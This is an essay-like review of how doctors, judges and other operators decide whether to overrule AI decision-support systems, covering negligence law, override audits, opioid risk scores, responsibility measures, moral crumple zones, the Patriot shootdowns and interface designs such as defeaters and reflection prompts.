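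Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, and that superior accuracy alone could not create one. A duty might arise if the system is lawfully in use and suitable for the patient, an authoritative body has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made its recommendation. In England, the endorsement might come from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which publishes clinical guidelines. A doctor who then departed from the recommendation would have to justify doing so by citing something about the patient or a recognised limitation of the system.

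Berz argues against a wider duty partly because a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. This argument fits awkwardly with English negligence law, which, as Berz explains, measures doctors against an ordinary competent colleague. That standard would mean little if every doctor could claim to be better than average. The argument would help the few doctors who have a measured record of outperforming the system.

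Another argument concerns the risk that the doctor is supposed to weigh. The American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

A doctor has no reliable value for P if she cannot learn how likely the system is to be wrong about her patient. Doctors do prescribe drugs based on average trial results, but Berz replies that regulators hold drugs to clearer standards than they hold AI, so a doctor learns less about the software from its approval. This argument is persuasive for now, but it will weaken if testing improves.

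Berz also fears that a duty based on average accuracy would sacrifice patients whom the training data represent poorly, such as people with rare conditions. This is a good reason to let doctors overrule the system for those patients, although doctors may also be less accurate with rare conditions. It is a weaker reason to let them ignore the system for patients it has been shown to diagnose better than they do.

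Berz's most general argument is that professionals must be able to give intelligible reasons for what they do, so a recommendation the doctor cannot question does not easily create a legal duty to comply. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven reach almost the opposite conclusion about moral obligation. They hold that a doctor may have to comply precisely because she cannot check the system. Both views could be correct. If the intensive-care doctor refuses to give the drugs because the patient looks stable, she may be taking an unjustified moral risk without being legally negligent. If she refuses because of the patient's recent brain surgery, she has the kind of specific reason Berz thinks a court should accept.

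Following the system does not guarantee protection from liability either. Berz thinks a doctor can normally rely on an endorsed system, but may be negligent if she ignores contrary signs or, in a serious case, acts on an unexplained prediction without checking it by other means. According to Sánchez, a doctor may currently be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Much of this is still prediction. Sánchez cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

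### Written reasons and override rates

Most decisions to overrule a system never lead to a lawsuit, but an employer can make each one more burdensome by requiring a written reason. Requiring reasons only for overruling encourages operators to accept the system's output, but it also discourages careless overrides and gives the hospital a list of cases in which the system may have been wrong.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, but required them to name other factors that independently supported the sentence. Judges must therefore give reasons even when they follow the score, which encourages them to examine the case as well. However, the rule is easy to satisfy, since a judge influenced by the score can usually find another factor that supports the same sentence.

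Sánchez endorses a more balanced rule that requires doctors to record their grounds for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one, and does not count "the system said so" as grounds. That would work well where doctors have time to look for evidence. The intensive-care doctor could not satisfy it either way, because she has only a vague impression to justify rejecting the recommendation, and her best reason for accepting it is the system's track record. A rule for emergencies would have to allow that track record as a reason.

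Hospitals have legal reasons to keep such records. Berz notes that English courts may hold missing evidence against the party that had a duty to preserve it, as they did with an employer that had not taken required noise measurements. But a partial record can be unfair to the operator. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings on the images. If the radiologist's reason for dismissing a mark is not stored with it, a lawyer who later reviews the images will find only the mark. The same article cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than half named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

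An employer might also audit how often each operator overrules the system. A high rate alone does not show whether the system is bad or the operator is overconfident. The bail judges who improved on the algorithm overruled it about as often as those who did worse than it.

The operator in the earlier calculation objects to 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of right ones. If the system errs once in a hundred cases, that operator overrules it about 5.75 per cent of the time. Someone who overruled it equally often but at random would look identical in the audit, yet would catch only about one error in 17. If managers told both to bring their rate below 1 per cent, the easiest way for each to comply would be to stop objecting. An audit that compared overrides with outcomes would be much fairer, though outcomes are often unknown.

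### Opioid scores and tools that protect their users

NarxCare, American software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, exposes doctors to scrutiny from outside the hospital. It draws on state databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, which law enforcement can access as well as prescribers, according to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*. In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Pozzi (2023) argues that doctors rely too much on the scores, partly because the software is opaque and partly because doctors labelled as overprescribers can face legal action.

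Pozzi describes Kathryn, whom a hospital discharged in July 2020 while her condition was still precarious. Her doctor mentioned her high NarxCare risk scores, and pharmacies also refused to serve her. She knew she had never misused drugs, but her word could not outweigh the score. NarxCare is meant to start a conversation between doctor and patient. Yet in a study Pozzi cites, doctors who saw a worrying prescription record for a new patient said they declined to prescribe, except for acute conditions they could verify.

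When a doctor prescribes opioids despite a high risk score, investigators can find the prescription in the database, but the database has no record of the pain a patient suffers when a doctor wrongly refuses. This imbalance may prevent some harm, since more than 106,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2021 and most of those deaths involved opioids. How many patients it harms depends largely on how accurate the scores are.

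Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, rebuilt the model from its technical specifications and tested several versions on patient records. Between 1 and 32 per cent of the patients these versions flagged were true cases, against a reported benchmark of 75 per cent. The real product may do better. If it does not, at least two in three flagged patients are false alarms, and doctors who protect themselves by refusing opioids to all of them are mostly refusing people who would not have misused the drugs. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that the president of the California Society of Addiction Medicine and 21 colleagues objected publicly in 2022, writing to the state's Department of Justice about the software's secrecy and the lack of independent research.

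A tool can protect its users even if they doubt it, as long as its scores look authoritative to anyone who might complain. This is why many of the Canadian judges and lawyers mentioned earlier preferred to use risk-assessment tools.

Other judges have felt free to ignore such tools. In research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, interviews with 23 criminal judges and other legal officials in one American state showed that judges routinely disregarded a risk tool meant to identify offenders who could safely receive an alternative to prison. They called it "useless" and "a waste of time". Following the tool would have meant more lenient sentences, for which the public is more likely to blame a judge, so ignoring it may have been safer.

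### When complying is the safe choice

As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed and how likely a jury is to blame the doctor afterwards. Suppose that every injured patient sues, and that jurors blame a doctor half the time if she followed the AI and three-quarters of the time if she overruled it, which are round figures from the brain-bleed experiment. Overruling then lowers her legal risk only if it cuts the chance of harm by more than a third.

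If complying with the system carries a 9 per cent chance of harm and overruling it carries a 7 per cent chance, overruling is better for the patient but raises the operator's chance of losing a lawsuit from 4.5 to 5.25 per cent. When the operator is nearly certain the system is wrong, overruling is usually safer for both of them. Their interests conflict in closer cases, where the operator has some evidence against the system but not much.

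Operators often have an incentive to choose the more cautious option, whether it comes from them or the AI. Participants in Madanay and colleagues' study penalised radiologists for recommending less testing than the AI, but not for recommending more. A radiologist who wants to avoid complaints therefore has reason to order further tests whenever either the software or their own reading raises a suspicion. If each wrongly suspects 10 per cent of healthy patients and their errors are independent, this policy will send 19 per cent of healthy patients for further tests. It will also detect more disease, so it may sometimes be right, but a radiologist who adopts it out of fear has not weighed the benefits against the burdens. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that this causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

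A decision that looks cautious in the file can be dangerous for the person affected. In the intensive-care case, that decision is to respond to the alarm by giving a drug that could seriously harm a stable patient. For a bail judge it is to detain the defendant, and for a doctor looking at a high NarxCare score it is to refuse the painkiller. The people harmed often have trouble proving it. A patient in pain, for example, may be unable to convince anyone that the score is wrong.

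The pressure to comply can also grow even if the system does not improve. Courts judge doctors partly by what other doctors do, and Tobia and colleagues predict that the legal incentive to accept AI advice will grow as its use becomes more common. If doctors comply out of fear, compliance becomes the custom, and the next doctor who overrules the system looks more unusual and has more to fear.

Some of this pressure may be useful. Most of the bail judges described earlier overruled the algorithm badly, so making them fear the personal consequences of overruling it could have prevented some crimes without detaining more people. But the same fear might also have discouraged the few judges who used their additional information well. Such fear can improve decisions only if operators who have good reasons for overruling face milder consequences. They do under Berz's legal test, because a doctor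 can justify an override by citing something about the patient or a known weakness of the system. They don't under an audit that only counts overrides, because it treats the doctor who knows about the brain surgery the same as a doctor who has a hunch.

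## Whether the operator becomes a component of the system

A doctor who complies with every alarm, whether because she fears a lawsuit or because the system is usually right, still has the authority to overrule it. Critics say such an operator has become a component of the system. They could mean that her judgment makes no difference to the outcome, that she does not act on reasons about the case, or that she is there only to take the blame. Any one of these can be true of an operator without the others being true.

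### Making a difference

A literal component does make a difference, since a machine may stop if one relay fails. The complaint about the doctor must therefore be that the outcome would be the same whatever she thought about the patient, so anyone willing to press the button could replace her.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, devised a way to measure this. They distinguish role responsibility, meaning the duties for which an operator answers to others, from causal responsibility, meaning what the operator actually contributes to the outcome. Let Y be the system's recommendation and X the operator's action. H(X) is the entropy of X, or how uncertain an observer is about the action before seeing the recommendation. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a simple yes-or-no system:

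causal responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The operator's share is 0 if the operator always complies, because the recommendation then leaves no uncertainty about the action, and 1 if the action is unrelated to the recommendation.

Douer and Meyer calculated the share for an ideal operator who makes the best use of all the information and has the same priorities as the system's designers. It drops below 20 per cent when the system's sensitivity (its ability to tell the two kinds of case apart) is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when that sensitivity is more than three times the operator's. They conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop does not give that person a major role.

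Operators contribute more when their priorities differ from the designers'. If the system is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is under 10 per cent when both require similar evidence before acting, but between 40 and 50 per cent when their thresholds differ more than tenfold. A doctor whose patient dreads bleeding may therefore contribute a good deal, even if the system is much better at diagnosis.

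Real operators do not always defer to the system as the model predicts. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students played factory inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a system's classification. Half the students did an easy version of the task and half a hard one. All of them worked with both a weaker system, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and a better one, which was right 87 per cent.

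| Task and system | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task, weaker system | 69% | 77% |
| Hard task, better system | 12% | 46% |
| Easy task, weaker system | 87% | 85% |
| Easy task, better system | 47% | 60% |

Students with the hard task and the better system kept nearly four times the model's recommended level of influence. Their sensitivity corresponds to about 84 correct answers in 100, against 87 for the system alone. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. They avoided becoming components but made more mistakes, so influence over the outcome is not worth protecting for its own sake.

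The measure can also give a careless operator a higher score than a careful one. Suppose a system recommends treatment in half of all cases, and operators overrule recommendations for and against treatment equally often. An operator who overrules the system only when she has a good reason, in one case in a hundred, scores about 8 per cent. One who overrules 5.75 per cent of recommendations at random scores about 32 per cent, and one who decides by tossing a coin scores 100 per cent. A doctor who checks every alarm and finds each one correct scores zero, although nobody would call her a component.

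### Acting on reasons about the case

Asking what would have changed the operator's mind reveals more than counting how often she complied. Suppose two doctors each comply with a hundred alarms. The first would have complied whatever she knew about the patients. The second would have overruled an alarm if the patient had just had brain surgery or a sensor had come loose, but neither ever happened. Their records are identical, yet only the first has behaved like a relay.

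By this test, the intensive-care doctor can comply because of the system's record and still be acting as a doctor, as long as she remains ready to overrule the alarm for a reason of this kind. Lack of time can take this readiness away. If she is too rushed to notice the scar from a recent brain operation, she will comply even if her intentions are good.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deference can undermine operators' autonomy even when they notice contrary evidence. They describe a radiologist whose software classifies a lung nodule as benign. He sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges, knows that the patient has smoked heavily, and is confident that both are warning signs. He judges that the nodule is probably not benign but discharges the patient without follow-up because he considers the software a higher authority. On many philosophical accounts, people do not act autonomously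 if they act on beliefs that they could easily recognise as incompatible. The radiologist is not autonomous on these accounts because he acts against his own conclusion.

Whether this is right depends on what he believes after seeing the software's result. If he still thinks the nodule is probably cancerous, sending the patient home makes no sense by his own standards. But if the result has changed his mind, he can consistently think that the edges look suspicious and that the nodule is probably benign. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that their argument does not cover operators who are unsure of themselves and trust the system more. Discharging the patient might still be wrong, because even a small chance of cancer can justify another scan, but that would be a mistake about risk, not a loss of autonomy.

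Jovchevski and colleagues base their argument about unsure operators on how trust changes. Autonomous people must be able to revise their beliefs, and the belief that a system is reliable rests largely on having seen it give correct answers. That belief should therefore weaken once wrong answers accumulate. But some operators repeatedly abandon correct judgments for the system's wrong advice and still trust it as much as before. This, they argue, is a reason to doubt that such operators are properly exercising their capacity to revise beliefs.

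They set no threshold, but simple statistics can help set one. If a system is supposed to err once in a hundred cases, an operator who sees three errors in a hundred can put them down to bad luck, because chance would produce at least three about 8 per cent of the time. Chance would produce six or more less than once in a thousand such runs, so an operator who still believed the original figure after six errors would be ignoring the evidence. But many operators, such as bail judges who wrongly detain someone on a system's advice, never learn of the errors. Their trust stays the same because they lack information, so it is weak evidence of how critically they can think.

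Jovchevski and colleagues put more weight on how operators see themselves. They argue that people act autonomously only if they believe they have the standing to decide, and that a workplace can erode that belief. People tend to think of software as objective. In a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, 84 students rated the same advice as more objective and rational when it supposedly came from an expert system than when it came from a person. If operators must give reasons only when they disagree with the system, its output becomes the default. Operators who get little practice also lose confidence in their own skill.

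That experiment is only indirect support, because it measured what the students thought of the advice, not what they thought of themselves. The intensive-care doctor may also correctly think that the system predicts circulatory failure better than she does and still see herself as the one who decides whether the patient gets the drug. Her autonomy is in danger if she comes to doubt her own judgment on questions that the system does not address, such as whether the patient would want the treatment.

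Defenders of deference reply that choosing to follow better advice is an exercise of judgment. People who hire a good lawyer and do what she recommends are still running their own lives. Similarly, a doctor could study the alarm's record beforehand, decide for which patients she would trust it, and then comply at night without reconsidering. She would have made her judgment with more time and better information than she has at the bedside. Jovchevski and colleagues leave room for this, since they allow operators to follow the system as long as they keep "deliberative ownership" of the decision by reflecting critically on it.

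This reply works for a doctor who has studied the system's record and would reconsider if it changed, but less well for a newly hired doctor who complies because the protocol requires it. She may have good reason to trust the people who wrote the protocol, but then most of the judgment was theirs. If nobody in the hospital has examined how the system performs on the hospital's patients, nobody has exercised the judgment the reply depends on.

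### What operators owe the people affected

Autonomy matters mainly to the operator, but the person whose life is at stake may also have a claim to a human judgment. Christof Heyns and Robert Sparrow developed this idea in the debate about autonomous weapons. As Jovchevski and colleagues summarise it, every human life has a worth that even an enemy in war must recognise. A machine cannot recognise that worth or feel concern for the people it kills. Letting a machine decide to kill people therefore fails to respect their dignity, and a human must stay in control and exercise moral judgment.

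Jovchevski and colleagues extend the argument to operators who defer to the system despite contrary evidence. Such an operator might admit that there were signs of an error but explain that the system had generally proved reliable. They think this explanation is not enough when fundamental human interests are at stake, because the operator owes the people affected reasons that bear on their case and has given only a reason for trusting the system. They add that a fatal error of this kind seems more morally troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system.

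They are right about an operator who has a specific reason to think the case is an exception, like the loan officer described earlier, but less convincing about one who has only a vague doubt. Suppose the intensive-care alarm is right nine times in ten and the patient dies from the drug. The doctor could tell the family that most patients with this alarm go into circulatory failure within hours, that waiting might have killed him, and that she knew of nothing about him that made the alarm less credible. This explanation appeals to the system's record, but it also describes the danger he was in.

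The comparison with a fully autonomous system is also doubtful. An operator who ignores evidence deserves criticism that no machine deserves, but it does not follow that the victim is worse off or that the arrangement is worse. The operator might at least have stopped the error. The stronger complaint is that the organisation can claim a human considered the victim's case when nobody really did.

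The argument is also weaker outside war. A targeting system picks out people to kill for someone else's purposes, whereas the alarm exists for the patient's benefit. Few patients would feel treated as objects by a doctor who gave them the treatment most likely to save their lives.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) makes an argument from dignity that fits courts and hospitals better. She argues that a defendant facing life in prison deserves a decision by someone who appreciates what is at stake for that person, which she calls bearing the moral weight of the decision. Without this, the defendant does not get what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect people are owed as human moral agents, even if an AI always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. Susienka also thinks that people who leave hard choices to machines may stop feeling responsible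 for their society, whereas judges who have to apply a punishment themselves keep asking whether it is just.

Susienka's argument allows a doctor to take advice from AI by endorsing a recommendation as her own judgment about this patient, aware of what it will mean for the patient's life. But Susienka doubts that the power to override the system is enough, because psychological and institutional pressures make people unlikely to use it. She is writing about decisions that are not urgent, so she asks more of a judge who has a week to consider a sentence than of a doctor who has three minutes. Even that doctor can bear some of the weight of the decision, for example by staying to see how the patient responds and speaking to the family herself.

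It is harder to say how much accuracy this kind of respect is worth. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Some defendants might prefer a more accurate decision to one from a judge who met them in person but jailed them needlessly.

### Dependence as an excuse

According to Rooksby, van den Hoven argued that epistemically enslaved users have lost the autonomy that responsibility requires. On this view, they are not morally responsible when the system's errors lead to disaster, even if their own actions caused it.

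Rooksby tests this excuse on the French police officers who shot the driver of a car wrongly listed as stolen. The test comes from the philosopher Ronald Milo, who holds that ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have been expected to avoid it and, given their ignorance, could not have avoided the act. The officers' ignorance may have been unavoidable, but Rooksby assumes that they had less deadly options. They still chose how to respond, so they are answerable for the shooting even if they are not responsible for their false belief.

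Rooksby could have gone further, because even a correct record would not have justified the shooting. Stealing a car is not by itself a reason to kill the driver. If the driver seemed to be threatening someone's life, only that threat could have justified the shooting, whether or not the computer listed the car as stolen. The officers' dependence on the computer explains why they took an interest in this driver, but it does very little to excuse the death.

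The intensive-care doctor who gives a needless drug has a much better defence. She could not have found out in time that the alarm was false, and giving the drug would have been right if the alarm had been real. Rooksby accepts that some operators have no reasonable alternative to doing what a system orders, and that they are not responsible for the result. If the doctor took the smaller risk on the evidence she had, she did nothing wrong and needs no excuse. She should still explain her decision to the family, but being answerable to them does not make her blameworthy.

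Van den Hoven thought operators' dependence on the system was at best a partial excuse, because they also have a duty to make sure they can do their work without causing harm.

### The moral crumple zone

Institutions may also blame operators too much. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest operator may become "simply a component" that protects the technology by bearing most of the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails. Elish stresses that this can happen by accident as well as by design.

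One of her examples is the partial meltdown in 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Indirect readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". But the control room had no direct display of important water levels. The accident also began when workers tried to clear a clogged pipe, which had caused trouble for weeks while managers chose not to shut down the reactor.

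These operators overruled an automatic safety system and made the accident much worse. Elish objects that they were blamed out of proportion to their control, given what their instruments showed. An operator can therefore affect the outcome and still become a scapegoat.

The claim that an operator is there *only* to take the blame is stronger. One way to test it is to ask what an organisation would lose by removing the operator. If it would lose only someone to blame, the claim is fair, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

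People can also take the blame for a system's errors when they had no recommendation to overrule. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe how a faulty accounting system led the British Post Office to wrongly prosecute 736 people who ran its branches. They call this automation bias because people accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, even though this meant believing that hundreds of branch managers were thieves. The Post Office in effect protected its software's reputation at the expense of the people who had to use it.

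Survey experiments suggest that adding a human supervisor shifts blame away from others. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI or robot was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. They judged everyone else associated with the machine less responsible when it was supervised. This shift is partly reasonable, because supervising a machine normally gives a person more control over it. But a company that appointed a supervisor with no real chance to intervene might benefit from the same shift.

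People may blame an operator even when they recognise that the operator could do little. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated how responsible a driver, the automated car and its manufacturer were for a crash, and whether the driver could have taken control successfully. According to a summary by PAVE, a group that educates the public about automated vehicles, participants blamed the driver most, although they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash.

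### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. The system had identified both as enemy missiles (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005).

In the British Ministry of Defence's account of what happened to the Tornado, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming directly towards them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, received no response and fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

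The crew's decision did make a difference. The British board of inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. The army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Besides the symbol, the lack of a response gave the crew some evidence for the system's classification, which makes it doubtful that automation bias explains the Tornado's loss. This evidence was weak, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not respond either, and the Tornado's transponder had failed. If the crew had noticed the display errors mentioned earlier, they had a reason to distrust the system in general, but not necessarily any sign that this target was an aircraft.

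Official investigators did not make the crew a moral crumple zone. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), the defence minister, told the British Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He listed the failed transponder, the Patriot system's broad criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, and rules of engagement that did not adequately protect friendly aircraft. The board's other factors included the crew's training, the battery's autonomous operation and the routing of aircraft, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003*.

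Yet the findings that cleared the crew come close to describing them as components of the system. The system classified the target, and the crew followed the rules for responding to that class of target. An army that trains people to trust a system cannot fairly blame them for trusting it, nor can it claim that they independently checked its classifications.

Organisations can choose how much influence to give operators. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that the US Army's handling of Patriot favours the system, while the US Navy's handling of its AEGIS combat system favours the human. They also describe a case in which bias against the automation in AEGIS caused harm, so giving people more influence did not remove the danger of a fatal mistake.

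### Feeling responsible

Operators' sense of responsibility can affect how carefully they work and how they cope after an accident. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this sense changes when software restricts what an operator can do. Their 274 participants watched videos from a self-flying delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times, and each time they had up to seven seconds to choose an action. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the six actions available, depending on the group. Participants could also reject every action, but that could not save the drone, and they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. The correct action was always available in the first nine rounds, but in the last round every action led to a crash.

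Participants who had only one action available felt less morally responsible than the others, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Whether the others had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. The restrictions improved accuracy only when they left a single action, which was bound to help because that action was the right one.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening operators' sense of responsibility, as long as some meaningful choice remains. But participants with several options had made more mistakes in earlier rounds and caused crashes that the single-option group had not, which might have made them feel more responsible. The final crash also weakens the link with meaningful choice, because participants with several options could not have prevented it with any of them. They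 may have felt more responsible because they had something to choose, whether or not the choice could change the result.

The students in Douer and Meyer's study judged their own contribution fairly well. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with the hard task rated their contribution at 4.3 with the weaker system and 2.5 with the better one, in line with the fall in their measured share. However, their ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. An operator who overestimates a system may therefore feel less responsible than she should.

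Working with a machine does not always make people feel less responsible, however. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had people make joint decisions about money with either another person or a machine. The type of partner had no effect on how responsible or guilty they felt. The decision was shared in both versions, so the experiment does not show how people would feel if a much better machine left them almost nothing to decide.

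Having options may be enough to make people feel responsible, so an organisation could encourage that feeling without giving them real control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which look like alternatives but cannot produce a better result. The intensive-care doctor can produce a better result by overruling the alarm, because some alarms are false. But if she has no evidence about which ones are false, overruling an alarm is little better than guessing, and she may still blame herself afterwards for not doing it.

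## Duties, design and law that keep overruling possible

A doctor with three minutes at the bedside has no time to gather the evidence she lacks against an alarm. Other people might have provided such evidence months earlier by testing the alarm on more kinds of patient, changing what the screen shows or scheduling a second doctor. Van den Hoven held that operators share the duty to prepare for such moments, but Rooksby thinks he asked too much of them.

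### Responsibility before the moment of decision

Van den Hoven started from two kinds of responsibility described by the philosopher Robert Goodin. A task responsibility is a duty to see that something gets done, such as treating a patient. A negative task responsibility is a duty to see that nobody comes to harm in the process. Van den Hoven added meta-task responsibility, the duty to ensure that one's working conditions make it possible to do the task without causing harm. A doctor who agrees to respond to alarms would therefore have to make sure that she can respond to them safely. If she later gives a needless drug because of a false alarm, she cannot simply say that she had no means of checking the alarm, because she also has to answer for the conditions she worked in.

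Rooksby finds such a duty more reasonable for people who work alone. She imagines a man who takes the bus to the butcher's every Saturday to buy meat. He has to keep his Saturdays free, find out which bus to catch and perhaps check that the butcher will have the meat. A hospital doctor depends on far more people and equipment. Taken literally, the doctor's meta-task responsibility would include checking that the software works and that every colleague she relies on does their job properly.

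Most users would fail if they tried to check the software. They might notice that its model of the world is wrong, as with the false alarms after brain surgery, but even specialists can miss bugs and faults that arise when systems interact. A doctor who hired a specialist would have to trust the specialist's result. It also makes little sense for each doctor to commission a separate test when the hospital could commission one for all of them.

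A screen mixes the software's calculations with what people have typed in, and users often cannot tell where an error came from. A nurse with a duty to ensure that the information was accurate might therefore have to investigate whether a senior doctor had entered a false figure, perhaps deliberately. Rooksby considers this an especially heavy burden for subordinates.

She therefore places the duty first on the hospital as a whole, which must make sure its staff can use the alarm safely. The hospital then assigns parts of that job to particular people according to what works best and what is fair. Those people need extra time and training. Everyone else needs a way to report that the hospital is failing in its duty, such as an internal ombudsman or an anonymous complaints office.

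Rooksby concedes that her reasoning best fits a group of equals, and a hospital is not one. A few managers usually choose the software and set the staffing levels. That seems a reason to hold those managers in particular responsible, since a duty that belongs to the whole hospital may leave nobody answerable for a disaster. Doctors keep a smaller duty that they can fulfil, which is to learn the alarm's known errors before a shift and report new ones. A doctor who never bothered to do so deserves some criticism, even if she could not have checked the alarm that night.

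Designers have duties too, because they decide what operators can see. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, describe control over medical AI as spread among developers, managers, doctors and patients. On the account they adopt, at least one of these people must understand what the system can really do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio think designers should plan for this from the start, because in medicine responsibility "cannot be merely an afterthought".

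### Showing operators why the system may be wrong

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, propose that designers build defeaters into decision-support systems. They borrow an engineering method for anticipating mechanical failures, in which designers list the ways a product could fail, estimate how likely and how serious each failure is, and plan a response. A system's output may be wrong because the system is not perfectly accurate, lacks relevant information, is biased, or relies on a meaningless correlation, or because the world has changed since its training, and each cause calls for a different warning.

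The designers of the intensive-care alarm might find in old records that alarms after brain surgery are often false. They would rate the possible harm as serious, since the drugs are dangerous. They could then have the software check the patient's file for recent brain surgery and, if it finds any, show that 65 in 100 alarms have been right in such patients, compared with 90 in 100 in others. This information is an undercutting defeater, which weakens the case for the alarm without showing that the patient is well. A new blood test with a normal lactate level would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence against the alarm's conclusion. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better at countering automation bias, since they show operators the contrary evidence itself.

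Operators also need to reach the information in time. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, the ship's system first correctly identified the plane as civilian. An operator then forgot to reset the system's range, and it picked up a military aircraft on the ground instead. The crew had a log of commercial flights, but the room was dark, sharp turns sent the papers flying, and the person checking the schedule was confused by the area's four time zones. Another screen showed that the plane was climbing, whereas an attacker would have been descending, but that screen was too far from the one the crew were using to follow the flight.

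Dutch tax officials had even less information. From 2013 their agency used an algorithm to score applications for benefits, and it wrongly marked many people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters. Managers chose to tell the official making the first assessment only whether an application was suspicious. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest showing officials which facts most influenced the score and how uncertain it was. Software can also test whether the result would change if the applicant had only one nationality. If it would, the official has a strong reason to distrust the result.

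However, a warning is a poor substitute for correcting a fault the designers already know. The agency should have removed nationality from the calculation, and the makers of the alarm should try to account for brain surgery. Defeaters are more useful for faults that designers cannot fix, or for facts that emerge only at the bedside.

Even good defeaters will often appear beside correct recommendations. Suppose an alarm is right nine times in ten, and a defeater accompanies half of its false alarms and a tenth of its true ones. In 1,000 alarms, the defeater will appear with 50 false alarms and 90 true ones, so a doctor who overruled the alarm whenever she saw the defeater would ignore more true alarms than false ones. The absence of a defeater raises the chance that the alarm is right only from 90 to 94 per cent, so an operator who treats a screen without warnings as proof still trusts the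 system too much.

Research on individual kinds of defeater is encouraging but limited. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite work from 2021 in which people made better decisions when the software flagged cases unlike its training data. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that too many defeaters could overload operators or become a formality, and say that researchers still have to find the right number for each kind of work.

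### Reflection prompts, confidence and explanations

A reflection machine is software that displays questions for the operator instead of giving another answer. In the lung-clot case, it might follow the recommendation of a full dose of blood thinners with the question, "What do you know about this patient that the system does not?" The doctor might then remember the patient's bad experiences with blood thinners. Another question could be whether the patient would be more afraid of another clot or of a serious bleed, which might lead the doctor to ask the patient.

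People could defer to the prompts as readily as to the original advice. Jovchevski and colleagues think this danger is limited because reflection machines ask questions rather than state facts. But if software asks "Could the sensor be loose?" only when the readings look odd, the question suggests that the readings may be wrong, so it works as a defeater and can mislead in the same way. If it asks every time, doctors will soon learn to click past it.

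Jovchevski and colleagues accept that compulsory reflection can become routine, and suggest unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the operator has written. They also accept that the method does not suit decisions made within seconds, although armed forces could use it when planning an operation. They cite research suggesting that prompts can strengthen critical thinking, but give no figures for errors prevented in hospitals or banks. A language model that talks to the same person for months may also adapt to them until its questions are no longer challenging.

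Displaying the system's confidence takes less of the operator's time. Suppose half of a system's alarms are right 98 per cent of the time and the other half 82 per cent, for an average of 90. If needless drugs are six times as bad as a missed failure, the doctor should give them only when the alarm is at least 86 per cent likely to be right. She would treat every patient if she knew only the average, but would withhold the drugs in half the cases if she could see the confidence for each alarm.

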